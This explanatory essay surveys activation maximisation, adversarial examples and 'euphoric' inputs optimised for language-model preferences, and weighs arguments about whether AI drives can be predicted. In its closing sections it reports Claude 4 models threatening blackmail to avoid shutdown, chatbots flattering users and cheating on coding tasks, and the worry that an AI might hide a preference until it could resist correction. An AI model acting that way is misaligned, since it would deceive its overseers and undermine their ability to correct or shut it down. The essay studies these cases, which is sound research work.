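When Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of word fragments that a reward model would overrate, the best one scored only moderately well. Similar searches on image-processing networks have been much more successful, regularly finding pictures that excite part of a network more than any photograph in a large collection does. Researchers have repeated the experiment with neurons in living animals.

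### Activation maximisation

An image network consists of units, each of which computes a number, its *activation*, from the numbers that other units pass to it. In a network that sorts photographs into categories, the last layer has one unit for each category, and the most active unit determines the answer. *Activation maximisation* is a search for the picture that makes a chosen unit respond most strongly:

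1. Choose a unit, such as the one for "candle".
2. Start with an image of random pixels.
3. Calculate how a slight change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation.
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the activation stops rising.

Each step changes an image *x* to *x* + η · ∂*a*/∂*x*, where *a* is the activation and η sets the step size. Unlike training, this changes the image rather than the weights.

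The result of the search depends heavily on which pictures it can reach. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^3010 possible versions, and hardly any look like a scene, so an unrestricted search tends to end in a pattern that excites the unit but means nothing to a person. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, restricted the search with a *generator*, a second network that turns a list of numbers into a picture resembling a photograph. They adjusted the list instead of the pixels, so the search could reach only pictures the generator could produce.

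The search produced recognisable candles and lawnmowers. The lawnmower picture also contained grass, which suggests that the unit had learned to respond to grass as well as the machine, because grass was a proxy for lawnmowers in the training photographs. But Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a picture excited a unit and how recognisable it was, so a realistic picture isn't evidence that the search has found what the unit responds to most.

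### Stronger than a million photographs

*Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) compares pictures built to excite a unit in a neural network with the 1,431,167 photographs in ImageNet, a standard research collection. It calls a picture a "super stimulus" for a unit if the picture excites that unit more than any of the photographs does.

Xiao and Kreiman's method, XDream, also uses a generator, but it doesn't need access to the network's weights. It generates 20 pictures, records a unit's response to each, then recombines and randomly alters the lists of numbers that produced the most successful ones. It repeats this for 500 rounds, trying 10,000 pictures in all. For one unit, the best photograph produced an activation of 40.55 and the best XDream picture 72.42, about 79 per cent more. Xiao and Kreiman tested roughly 100 units in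 each of four layers of seven networks, and found superstimuli for the vast majority. The winning picture for a "loudspeaker" unit had features reminiscent of loudspeakers but didn't show a realistic one, much as Tinbergen's red rod had some features of a gull's bill without looking like a gull.

XDream needs only a response to each picture, so it also works on a brain. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, recorded from six macaque monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second while the monkey looked at a fixed point. The firing of one neuron or a small cluster guided the search, which lasted one to three hours.

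The strongest responses to evolved pictures were significantly higher than the strongest responses to natural comparison images in 24 of 46 experiments, and significantly lower in one. For one neuron, which responded best to monkeys' heads and torsos among 2,550 natural images, the search produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish patch with dark spots. At another site, a photograph of an animal-care worker in a mask and gown drew a slightly stronger response than the evolved pictures. Ponce and colleagues suggest that the evolved pictures may lie outside what the animals would normally encounter. However, the comparison sets were far smaller than ImageNet, so a natural image that draws a stronger response could exist.

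In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, while mice saw about 5,000 photographs. They trained a network overnight to predict the responses and used activation maximisation on the network to build new pictures. Over the following days, they showed these pictures to the mice and recorded the same neurons. For comparison, they searched 5,000 new photographs for the best patch of the same size, position and contrast. In one mouse, 114 of 150 neurons responded more to the built picture, 52 of them significantly, while 11 responded significantly more to the natural patch.

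The mouse pictures also closely resembled the natural patches that excited the neurons most. An image can therefore excite a neuron more than natural images do without looking unnatural, at least in an early visual area where neurons respond to corners, textures and curved strokes.

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two simultaneous searches for images that excite the same site in a monkey's visual cortex. One used a generator that draws textures, and the other used a generator that draws realistic objects. In one example, the texture search ended at a brown curved surface and the object search at a bird-like creature on grass. The site fired about equally to both, apparently because both contained a similar curved edge. The "strongest" input found for the same neurons can therefore look very different depending on the generator.

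They also tested what happens beyond the best picture. After searches that had raised firing strongly, they altered the picture step by step in many directions and found 342 directions that affected the response. In 52 per cent of them the response rose to a peak and then fell, and in 12 per cent it kept rising or kept falling. After less successful searches, the figures were 25 and 36 per cent. A response that seems to rise without limit may therefore peak further out, as the gull chicks' pecking did when Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the rod.

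### A model of the face area

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied activation maximisation to TRIBE v2, a model of the human brain. The model predicts the activity that a brain scanner would record while someone watches a video. It takes its visual information from V-JEPA 2, a large network trained on video. One target was the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. Bladon and Bent restricted the search to coarse greyscale patterns instead of using a generator, and penalised pictures that also excited the rest of the cortex.

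| Picture | Predicted activity in the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | +0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | +0.080 |
| Optimised picture | +0.339 |

The optimised picture contained recognisable facial features and produced a predicted response about four times as strong as the photograph did. This is a weaker result than XDream's, because Bladon and Bent compared their picture with one photograph instead of a million. The model had also learned from video, so a still face may excite it less than a moving one. Nobody has scanned a person to see whether the picture has the same effect on a brain.

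Allowing colour raised the predicted activity only slightly, to 0.343, but the search now added a fine pink and teal texture over the face. Bladon and Bent think this texture exploits quirks of the network that have little to do with faces.

### Adversarial examples

Such quirks are best known from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to change a network's output. For example, changing every pixel in a photograph of a dog by an amount too small to see can make a network classify it as a cat. The search for such a change resembles activation maximisation, except that it starts from a real photograph and must stay close to it.

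Adversarial examples still differ from supernormal stimuli. Suppose a network answers "cat" whenever its cat unit is more active than its dog unit. An adversarial picture of a dog only has to make the cat unit the more active of the two, and both activations can stay within their ordinary range. A supernormal stimulus has to raise the cat unit's activation above the level that any natural picture produces, whether or not the answer changes. In the terms used for sucralose and the candy bar, the adversarial dog picture is decoupled, because the cat unit responds without a cat, but it isn't necessarily exaggerated.

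One picture can be both, because a search that continues after the network's answer has changed may push the cat unit's response above its natural maximum while the picture still shows a dog. The coloured face picture is also a mixture, since part of the extra-strong response to it came from real facial features and part from texture.

Researchers still disagree about why such small changes work. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the effect to *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the category but that a slight change can reverse. A photograph of a dog might contain faint pixel patterns that usually appear in photographs of cats. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

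Their most surprising experiment can be illustrated with cats and dogs. They altered dog pictures until a network classified them as cats, then labelled them "cat". They did the reverse with cat pictures and trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled images. The new network still did well on ordinary photographs, so it must have learned something from the alterations that also holds for real cats and dogs. This helps explain why an adversarial example built for one network often fools another with a different design.

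On this account, non-robust features are proxies in the same sense as sweetness, and a search can produce them without the object they usually accompany. But *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are entangled with features people recognise, so they may be less strange than they look in isolation. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features at all. It calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning errors in one particular set of weights. They are harder to predict from the training data than proxies are.

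People mostly don't respond to the same images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to humans, who still see a dog when shown an altered picture of one. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that our eyesight may not be sharp enough, or that we can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. It also mentions evidence that human perception may be vulnerable to some attacks. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* reports that pictures designed for the human brain do have an effect. The study used a model of human vision to choose and generate pictures for a desired pattern of brain activity. However, these pictures came from a generator of realistic objects and were not ordinary photographs with invisible changes.

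In the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, removing non-robust features from the training images made networks less vulnerable but also less accurate on ordinary photographs. Newer and larger networks still have the weakness. For example, the colour search found texture that exploited it in V-JEPA 2, a model from 2025. The search didn't measure how small a change would be enough to alter a current model's answer, or how often an attack would succeed.

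### Unfamiliar inputs that nobody searched for

Most unfamiliar inputs have the opposite effect. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight image and text datasets, with inputs that differed more and more from the training data. The networks' outputs usually drifted towards a constant, close to the single answer that would have done best in training if the network had ignored its input. A classifier with ten equally common categories, for example, would drift towards giving each a probability of about 10 per cent.

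This happens because training tunes the weights to the patterns in familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input matches the weights poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the parts of the network that don't depend on the input determine the answer.

The training determines whether the constant answer is cautious. In one experiment, the reward was 1 point for a correct classification, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. Random guessing among ten categories averages (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5 points, so a network trained to predict these rewards declined more often as the pictures became noisier. An ordinary classifier, which had never learned to decline, kept guessing.

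Adversarial inputs were an exception. When Kang and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool a network, its internal signals grew instead of shrinking, and its answers moved away from the constant answer instead of toward it. The researchers suggest that the search for these alterations had aligned the images more closely with the network's weights.

A search can move a unit's activation much further than random pixel changes of the same size. Suppose a unit adds up the 65,536 pixels of a 256 by 256 greyscale image, each multiplied by a weight of either *w* or −*w*, and every pixel then gets brighter or darker by a tiny amount ε. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the activation typically moves by √65,536 · *w*ε = 256*w*ε. If a search matches each direction to the sign of the weight, nothing cancels and the activation moves by 65,536*w*ε, which is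 256 times as much.

A change that wasn't designed to excite a network can still trigger a proxy by chance. Kang and colleagues also tested networks that estimate a person's age from a photograph. Blurring the faces moved the estimates towards the constant answer, but adding speckled noise raised them. The researchers suspect that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

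Reversion to a constant answer only partly weakens the argument from sucralose. If an AI's evaluation of outcomes worked like these networks, the AI would give most strange outcomes middling scores and have no reason to choose them. But a few overrated outcomes would be enough to mislead an agent that picks the highest-scoring of many options, provided the agent could find those outcomes and bring them about.

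### From a unit to a whole system

A high firing rate isn't a preference in the way that a gull chick's pecking is. A unit that detects loudspeakers doesn't seek them, and the monkeys in the experiments by Ponce and colleagues didn't choose between an evolved picture and a photograph. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* comes a little closer to behaviour by relating the pictures that most excite neurons to where monkeys look, but an animal may look at something because it is frightening or new.

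Behaviour also depends on many units at once. The picture that most excited the modelled face area lowered predicted activity in a neighbouring area for places to −0.147, below its normal level. If an agent's choice depended on both areas, it might prefer a different picture. A search can sometimes excite many units together, though. When Ponce and colleagues used the average response of up to 32 recording sites to guide the search, 61, 93 and 99.5 per cent of the sites in three monkeys fired more by the end.

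The image that most excites a unit shows only part of what the unit responds to. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes images built to produce the weakest response as well as the strongest, because weak responses can reveal other features that affect a neuron. A drive may similarly include aversions, which would limit the outcomes an agent accepted.

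An agent acting in the world would be limited by its materials, the effort or expense of using them and its other drives, much as the generator limits the images. The same drive could therefore produce something recognisable under some restrictions and something bizarre under others. Predicting the result requires knowing both the drive and the restrictions, and a much more capable AI would presumably face fewer restrictions.

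Findings about a single unit apply most directly to the whole system when that unit's output rates the options and the system acts on the rating. A reward model's score plays this role while a chatbot trains against it. It is less clear whether a finished language model's choices depend on a comparable overall rating. Researchers have begun to test this by optimising inputs to the model, using its choices as the objective.

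## Inputs optimised for what language models prefer

The closest existing test of whether a language model's preferences have superstimuli is *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a Center for AI Safety report by Richard Ren and colleagues. They built texts, images and internal inputs that models prefer to the natural inputs in the same tests, and called them *euphorics*.

The report measures what it calls *functional wellbeing*, or how much a system behaves as though some experiences were good for it and others bad. It takes no position on whether language models are conscious.

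### From choices to a utility scale

The method builds on *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between hypothetical states of the world. Ren and colleagues instead wanted to measure preferences about things that happen to the model. According to Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they gave a model transcripts of two conversations, laid out as if it had taken part in both, and asked, "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" The conversations included creative work, clerical chores, abuse from users and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. They also used images and audio clips.

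They then looked for numbers that would predict the choices. In the model they used, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each option has an average utility μ and a spread σ. The language model behaves as if it drew a value for each option from a bell curve with that average and spread, and picked the higher one. So

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If A has an average of 1.5, B has an average of 0.5, and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose A about 76 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula for reward models works in much the same way, but doesn't give each option its own spread.

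If a model firmly preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of averages could fit its choices. Ren and colleagues found the choices of 56 language models reasonably coherent, and more so in larger models. They also asked models to rate from 1 to 7 how happy each experience had made them. In 42 models, these ratings had a moderate average correlation of 0.47 with the utilities from paired choices, and the agreement was also stronger in larger models.

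Paired choices reveal only differences in utility, because adding 10 to every average would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Ren and colleagues therefore used a further technique to find a *zero point*, which separates experiences the model treats as good from those it treats as bad. Bundles of experiences show what such a point would mean: adding an experience above zero to a bundle should make the bundle more attractive, and adding one below zero should make it less so. The Center for AI Safety gives these results, which are for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro:

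| Kind of conversation | Utility |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding and debugging | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Producing low-quality search-engine content | −1.17 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| Jailbreak attempt | −1.63 |

The researchers gave leading models the same 500 realistic conversations and calculated the share that were not clearly negative for each model. Grok 4.2 had the highest share and Gemini 3.1 Pro the lowest, according to Gioino (2026) in the Fortune article *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*. The smaller model in each family had a higher share than the larger one.

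### How the researchers searched

To make the images, Ren and colleagues used activation maximisation, but maximised the model's preference instead of one unit's activation. Each image started as 256 by 256 pixels of random noise. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026) describes one such search in detail, on Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, an open model that accepts text and images. The image's utility began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and levelled off near +4.5 well before the search ended at 500 steps.

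Text is harder to optimise than images because a word can't change by a tiny amount, as a pixel can. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to train a text generator, rewarding it for descriptions that the target model preferred. They also made *soft prompts*, lists of numbers that go directly into the network in place of words and need not correspond to readable text.

One text, optimised for Qwen 2.5 72B, describes sunlight through leaves, children laughing nearby, fresh bread, a cup of tea and a loved one's hand, and ends in a string of words such as "safe, loved, happy, content, at peace". The images look like coloured static to a person, but when the researchers asked models what the images showed, the answers included kittens, baby pandas, hearts, smiley faces, a woman holding a laughing baby, and a Buddha in a garden.

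The text looks so ordinary partly because the researchers restricted the search. theposthumanist, in *When Will Enough Be Enough?*, a blog post about the report, explains that these texts had to describe something that could plausibly happen. Without this rule, the search produced texts that did not look human at all. The generators used with image networks had a similar effect. The cosy afternoon is therefore the best option the search found among plausible scenes, and may be far from the model's favourite text of any kind. (Whether the human content of such texts shows that human concepts anchor a model's preferences is a separate question.)

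### How strongly models prefer them

In the most widely reported result, models preferred a cosy afternoon to a cure for cancer, as the Center for AI Safety puts it in *AISN #72*. Models also chose a euphoric text over saving a human life in some contrived comparisons. The Center calls such preferences "alien to human values".

The wording of the question matters, because a person could truthfully answer that a quiet afternoon with friends would make them happier than reading that cancer had been cured, and still choose the cure if they could. Choosing the afternoon over someone's life is harder to explain this way, but the models were still only comparing descriptions, and their choice had no consequences.

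The images did as well as the texts. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that, in a ranking of 30 images and 644 text descriptions, the euphoric images beat 97 to 100 per cent of the descriptions, including the end of world hunger. But Williams writes that Ren and colleagues did not test preferences across different media, so the comparison with other images is the safer evidence. Even that comparison is much less demanding than Xiao and Kreiman's search, in which superstimuli had to beat more than a million photographs. Some ordinary photograph in a collection that large might rival the euphoric images.

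In a further experiment, models chose repeatedly among four doors, which led to euphoric images, appealing natural images, unappealing natural images, and images optimised to be disliked. Each model wasn't told which door was which. It had to open each door once, then chose freely for the rest of the 100 rounds. Random choice would pick the euphoric door 25 per cent of the time. Qwen 2.5 VL 32B picked it 61 per cent of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78 per cent, and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82 per cent.

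The experiment is better evidence of a superstimulus than of addiction, the comparison Ren and colleagues make. The models, unlike the jewel beetles, could have chosen a natural alternative, and they mostly didn't. Addiction usually involves continuing despite harm, but opening a door carried no penalty for the model. Any learner that returns to whichever option it rates highest would behave the same way.

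A euphoric image can outrank the end of world hunger in a model's preferences, but these images had a much smaller effect when the researchers offered them as a reward for carrying out requests that safety training teaches models to refuse. The models complied more often than when the researchers offered neutral images, but the difference was usually no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases less than 5.

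The images also changed how models responded to other things. With a euphoric image present, the share of test conversations that were not clearly negative rose from 79.3 to 96.3 per cent. Average self-reported happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and open-ended answers became more positive in tone. Scores on five standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, conversation, instruction-following and programming did not drop meaningfully, so the images were not simply confusing the models.

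Ren and colleagues also ran the search in reverse to find the inputs that models least prefer. *AI Wellbeing* cautions against such research without strong community support.

### A fooled eye or a satisfied preference

Ren and colleagues optimised the images only for paired choices, but the model's self-reports and the tone of its other answers changed too. This is their reply to a sceptic who could say that the images, which came from the same kind of search as adversarial examples, merely trick the model into giving a particular answer. A trick that affected only the choice between "A" and "B" wouldn't change the model's self-reports or tone.

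The images may change what the model perceives rather than what it prefers. If the pixel patterns make the vision part of the network register kittens and smiling babies, a model that responds to pleasant pictures in the usual way would choose the image, report being happy and write cheerful sentences. All the measures would move together because they all depend on the same mistaken perception. But this can't be the whole explanation if the natural images included real pictures of kittens, because the euphoric images scored higher than all the natural ones. The euphoric images may combine more pleasant features than a photograph can, much as the red rod combined the features that gull chicks peck at.

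A euphoric image optimised for one model has little or no effect on another, whereas ordinary adversarial examples often transfer between models. This suggests that euphoric images depend less on patterns that networks share and more on incidental details of one network's weights.

Those accidents could lie in how the network sees or in what it prefers. Two models might both favour kittens but recognise one in different patterns of noise. Swapping readable texts between models would better test whether they share preferences, since a description of warm bread means much the same to both. If their preferences did differ, that would fit Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that AI systems acquire odd proxies, but it would also make those proxies hard to identify in advance.

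### Stated choices and behaviour

An agent can make consistent choices without having a drive that produces them. In an October 2026 review, Williams distinguishes a utility scale that summarises choices from an internal quantity that causes them. The paired choices establish only that the first exists. In 12 open models, Ren and colleagues predicted choices from the network's internal activity with 82.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.6 per cent from the fitted utilities. This suggests that the network represents something like utility, but the team didn't alter that activity to see whether the choices changed.

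According to Williams, Gilg and colleagues found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracked how much the model preferred each task, and pushing the activity along that direction could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. This steering worked in Gemma-3-27B but not in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Removing the direction left ordinary choices almost unchanged, so it is at most part of the mechanism behind them.

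For their own behavioural check, Ren and colleagues gave models a "stop button", a tool that let them end a conversation at any time. Models used it more in conversations with lower utility, though the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams points out that a model may simply have learned which requests are inappropriate, which could lead it both to end the conversation and to report that it was unpleasant. He suggests keeping the conversation the same and changing only the internal activity that predicts utility.

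In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested the link more directly for ordinary topics. They first asked several of Anthropic's models, 300 times each, what they would like to talk about. They then built a virtual environment with four rooms, each holding 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. After touring all four rooms, the model could choose where to go and what to read. In later runs, the researchers attached costs and rewards to the options.

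Tagliabue and Dung found reliable correlations between what models said they preferred and what the models did, though the agreement was stronger in some models and conditions than in others. In a separate questionnaire about wellbeing, rewording the prompts without changing their meaning altered the models' answers. The researchers remain unsure whether they have measured welfare. Their experiment with rooms is better evidence than a paired choice of whether stated preferences predict behaviour, because a model had to act on its preference over many steps. But they did not use optimised inputs, so their results can't show whether a model would make an effort to get a euphoric one.

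The models may also be role-playing. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that the apparent feelings might belong to a character, with the system "representing what a helpful assistant would feel in this situation". Asking a model which experience made it happier may prompt it to play a character who can be happy. Gilg and colleagues found that preferences changed when a model took on a different persona. Ren replied in the same article that some behaviour, such as preferring a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later, is unlikely to come from deliberate training. This is a weak defence because people show the same impatience, and a model could have learned it from their writing during pretraining.

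Williams concludes that nobody has yet shown that language models have *functional valence*, meaning states that play the role of pleasure and displeasure. The studies he reviews found internal states that respond systematically to good and bad situations. But they mostly did not test whether these states motivate a model to seek more or less of something, belong to the model rather than to any character it describes, or bias its attention, memory and judgement as moods do in animals.

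The argument from sucralose requires less than this. One of Williams's alternative explanations is that the states are closer to desires or preferences, and a preference that reliably directed behaviour would be enough. A more serious problem for the argument is the possibility that a model only has a habit of reporting preferences, because that habit might not affect what the model does when it has a job to finish. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes a suitable test, which is whether a state predicts behaviour outside the setting that induced it. The repeated choice between doors provides a little evidence of this, since the models acted on their preference as well as reporting it, but they did so in a game designed around the same images.

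### Who made the new options

Williams rejects the comparison with drugs because the doors led to pictures, not direct changes in the model's internal state. He writes that euphorics "are more like superstimuli".

The euphoric images are in one respect a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares than sucralose. They scored above the natural images despite containing nothing that a person would recognise as valuable, whereas a drive for sweetness has no reason to rank sucralose above sugar. The experiment therefore supports the claim that new options can change what a system ranks first, and that its new favourite can look nothing like its old one. It is weaker evidence of how far the preference is from the training target, because developers don't train chatbots to rank pictures, and nobody knows exactly what this preference is a proxy for.

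The experimenters, however, used their access to the weights to create the options, and the models only chose among them. Similarly, Tinbergen made the red rod that the chicks pecked at. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a capable AI would look for such options itself and give up other things to get them. An AI that can write machine-learning code could run the same search on a copy of its own weights, but the models in these experiments had no chance to do so. Offering them more euphoric images also seldom persuaded them to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

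## Whether an AI's wants can be predicted from its training

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an advanced AI's wants will differ from its training target, and that nobody can predict how. One claim can be true without the other. Developers knew for years that reward models overrate long answers, so they could predict that error. But nobody knew what a euphoric image would look like until Ren and colleagues ran their search.

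People can also be sure that an AI won't have the wants its developers intended without knowing what it will want instead. *IABIED Book Review*, a summary of the book's arguments and the main replies to them, compares this to a lottery, in which a player can't predict the winning number but can be almost certain that it won't be theirs. The comparison assumes that the intended wants are no more likely than any others, but developers choose the training data and rewards to favour them. How sure anyone can be that the AI will want something else therefore depends on how strongly training favours the intended wants over others that fit the same training.

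### Many drives that fit the same training

In 2022, researchers trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin.

*IABIED Book Review* lists four drives that would have earned full reward in training: towards the coin, the end of the level, yellow things or round things. Like the possible drives of the barn-painting robot, all four would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the rewards could not favour one over another, a problem called *underdetermination*. Moving the coin distinguishes the drive towards the end of the level from the other three. To distinguish those three from each other, the researchers would need further levels, perhaps one with a yellow square and one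 with a round grey stone. More varied training can remove this kind of ambiguity, but only if it includes situations in which the drives would lead to different behaviour.

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so training is more likely to produce some drives than others, even when they fit the data equally well. The review points out that training can therefore favor a proxy over the developers' target when the proxy is simpler. But some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this tendency also undermines any case for AI going wrong that rests on counting the drives that fit the data. If training reliably finds the simplest drive, researchers could learn in advance which drive that is, whether or not they want it.

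In chapter 4 of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a powerful AI's preferences might be so chaotic that "if you tried it twice, you'd get different results each time". Researchers can test this on today's systems by training the same network twice from different random starting weights. The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope, a critic of Yudkowsky, cites evidence that networks with similar training develop similar internal representations. Euphoric images did not carry over between language models, but this doesn't settle the question because those models were not two runs of the same training.

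### Ice cream and bear fat

Yudkowsky's favourite example of an unpredictable preference is ice cream. On a podcast in 2023, he said that our ancestors had never met a food with so much sugar, salt and fat together. A reader objected that they could have poured honey over animal fat:

| Food | Sugar | Fat | Salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ice cream | 20% | 10% | 0.08% |
| 30% honey, 70% animal fat | 25% | 70% | 0.1% |

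Yudkowsky conceded the point but thought it made the example both more meaningful and harder to explain. People's liking for ice cream depends partly on its being cold, and nothing obvious about the ancestral environment would have suggested that. Another reader speculated that people evolved to reject food that tastes too sweet, and that cold dulls ice cream's sweetness enough for them to accept it.

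Ice cream doesn't contain as much sugar, fat and salt as a food can have, so people's enjoyment must peak somewhere below the maximum. This weakens ice cream as an example of an exaggerated stimulus, but makes it a better example of a preference that is hard to predict from a list of ingredients.

In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, an alien expects people to crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes rather than ice cream. A blogger bought a jar of rendered bear fat and served it this way at a writing retreat. About ten people came, and six filled in a survey. Bear fat and ice cream both averaged 8.5 out of 10. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both full marks. The six had volunteered to try bear fat, and they rated ice cream from memory.

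Yudkowsky replied that supermarkets don't sell the dish. Other readers answered that bears are much harder to farm than cows, and that cream is easier to digest than pure fat. An alien who knew about farming and digestion might have ruled out bear fat. But the readers already knew the answer, and one of them asked whether anybody could make an equally good prediction about a fact of evolution they hadn't yet learned.

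The tasting suggests that the alien was roughly right about what people enjoy but wrong about what they produce. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument concerns what an AI would produce, so supermarkets are more relevant evidence than the tasting. However, supermarkets stock ice cream partly because cream is cheap, and cost would limit a superintelligence much less. If bear fat were as easy to get as cream, the alien's guess might have been fairly accurate.

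The blogger also needed only one jar to find out that some people liked the dish. The alien in the example works from a theory of evolution and never has anyone taste the food. AI developers don't have to predict everything from theory, because they can offer a model new options and see which it prefers. But they can test only the options they think of or find by searching, and the results are useful only if the model would make the same choices outside the tests.

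### Pope's objection to the comparison with evolution

Pope thinks we can learn almost nothing from human evolution about how AI training will turn out. Natural selection acts on genes, which set up a brain's learning process and determine what it finds rewarding. Each brain then learns from its own experience, and natural selection can't correct what the brain has learned. It also couldn't have made our ancestors pursue reproductive fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights, which correspond to the connections in a brain rather than to genes, so Pope thinks AI training resembles how one person learns over a lifetime.

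On this account, a modern person learns to like ice cream by eating it. The taste triggers a reward, which makes the person more likely to eat ice cream again. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, not a case of a system that learned its preferences on the savannah and then encountered something unfamiliar. Anyone who could see the rewards would have predicted the result. Pope's lesson for AI is simply not to reward bad actions.

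One reader asked Pope whether his argument amounted to telling developers to use the correct reward. Pope replied that he was only denying that ice cream reveals a special problem, not proposing a method. He grants that avoiding bad rewards may be hard, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know.

That concession matters because a reward model does roughly the same job for a chatbot that taste does for a person. If the reward model overrates padding, the chatbot will learn to pad its answers by the same process Pope describes. To predict this before training, developers would have to know how the reward model scores kinds of answers the chatbot hasn't written yet. Unlike natural selection, though, developers can watch the scores during training and step in when a bad answer scores highly.

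Yudkowsky and Soares reply that being able to adjust every weight doesn't tell developers what the weights do. According to an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people who train AI systems are more like natural selection than like engineers. The CoinRun result supports this reply. Training adjusted the agent's weights directly and rewarded only the right outcome, but the agent still learned to run to the end of the level. Pope's distinction implies that developers have more influence over an AI's drives than natural selection had over ours, but training still underdetermines those drives.

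### Selective breeding

The AI researcher Paul Christiano considers natural selection a fairly weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape training. He prefers the comparison to animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits, at least across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept carefully running the breeding programme, it might fail only far beyond present human abilities. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes the same correction to the book's fourth chapter.

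A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking personally, used tigers as an example. Selection made tigers hard to see for their prey, which can't easily tell orange from green, but left them bright orange to humans. Developers may similarly shape the behaviour they check while something they don't check turns out strangely. Even breeders who know dogs well have produced pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe. The staff member added that breeders at least start with a familiar animal whose traits vary in fairly predictable ways, while an AI can vary in many more ways.

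In some respects, developers have more control than breeders. They can specify billions of examples of the output they want, while no breeder could produce a dog that speaks English. Breeding is therefore a better guide than natural selection to how much developers can influence, but the tiger is still a fair warning about traits that nobody measures. Christiano's prediction also depends on breeders being careful and still able to recognise friendliness as their animals become cleverer.

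Breeders can also correct mistakes in the next generation. When a chatbot starts giving a new kind of answer that its reward model overrates, developers can add examples and retrain it, perhaps within weeks. Evolution could not make such a correction before people invented ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that correction works only while an AI is too weak to resist it, so once an AI could defeat its makers, their attempt to align it would have to work the first time.

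A group of AI developers who reviewed the book doubt there will be a sharp line between "before" and "after". They compare a future AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. If AI systems spend years in this intermediate range, people will have time to notice problems and correct them. The disagreement is therefore about when an unforeseen preference would appear. Retraining can deal with it if it appears while the AI is still correctable, but not if the AI needs great power to get what it most wants and hides the preference until it has that power.

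### Whether the argument makes testable predictions

The same reviewers accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could refute. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and the systems rarely plot against anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence, because developers train chatbots to seem friendly and many different drives could produce friendly behaviour. The reviewers reply that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might likewise be planning to poison everyone, but that it isn't reasonable to believe this without specific evidence.

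Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence that they say fits a theory of "alien drives", including chatbots that flatter users, cheat on programming tasks or blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. All of these look like human misbehaviour to the reviewers.

The cause of the blackmail is now better understood. In the scenario, an AI working with a company's emails learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities might have caused it as a side effect, or safety training might have left a gap.

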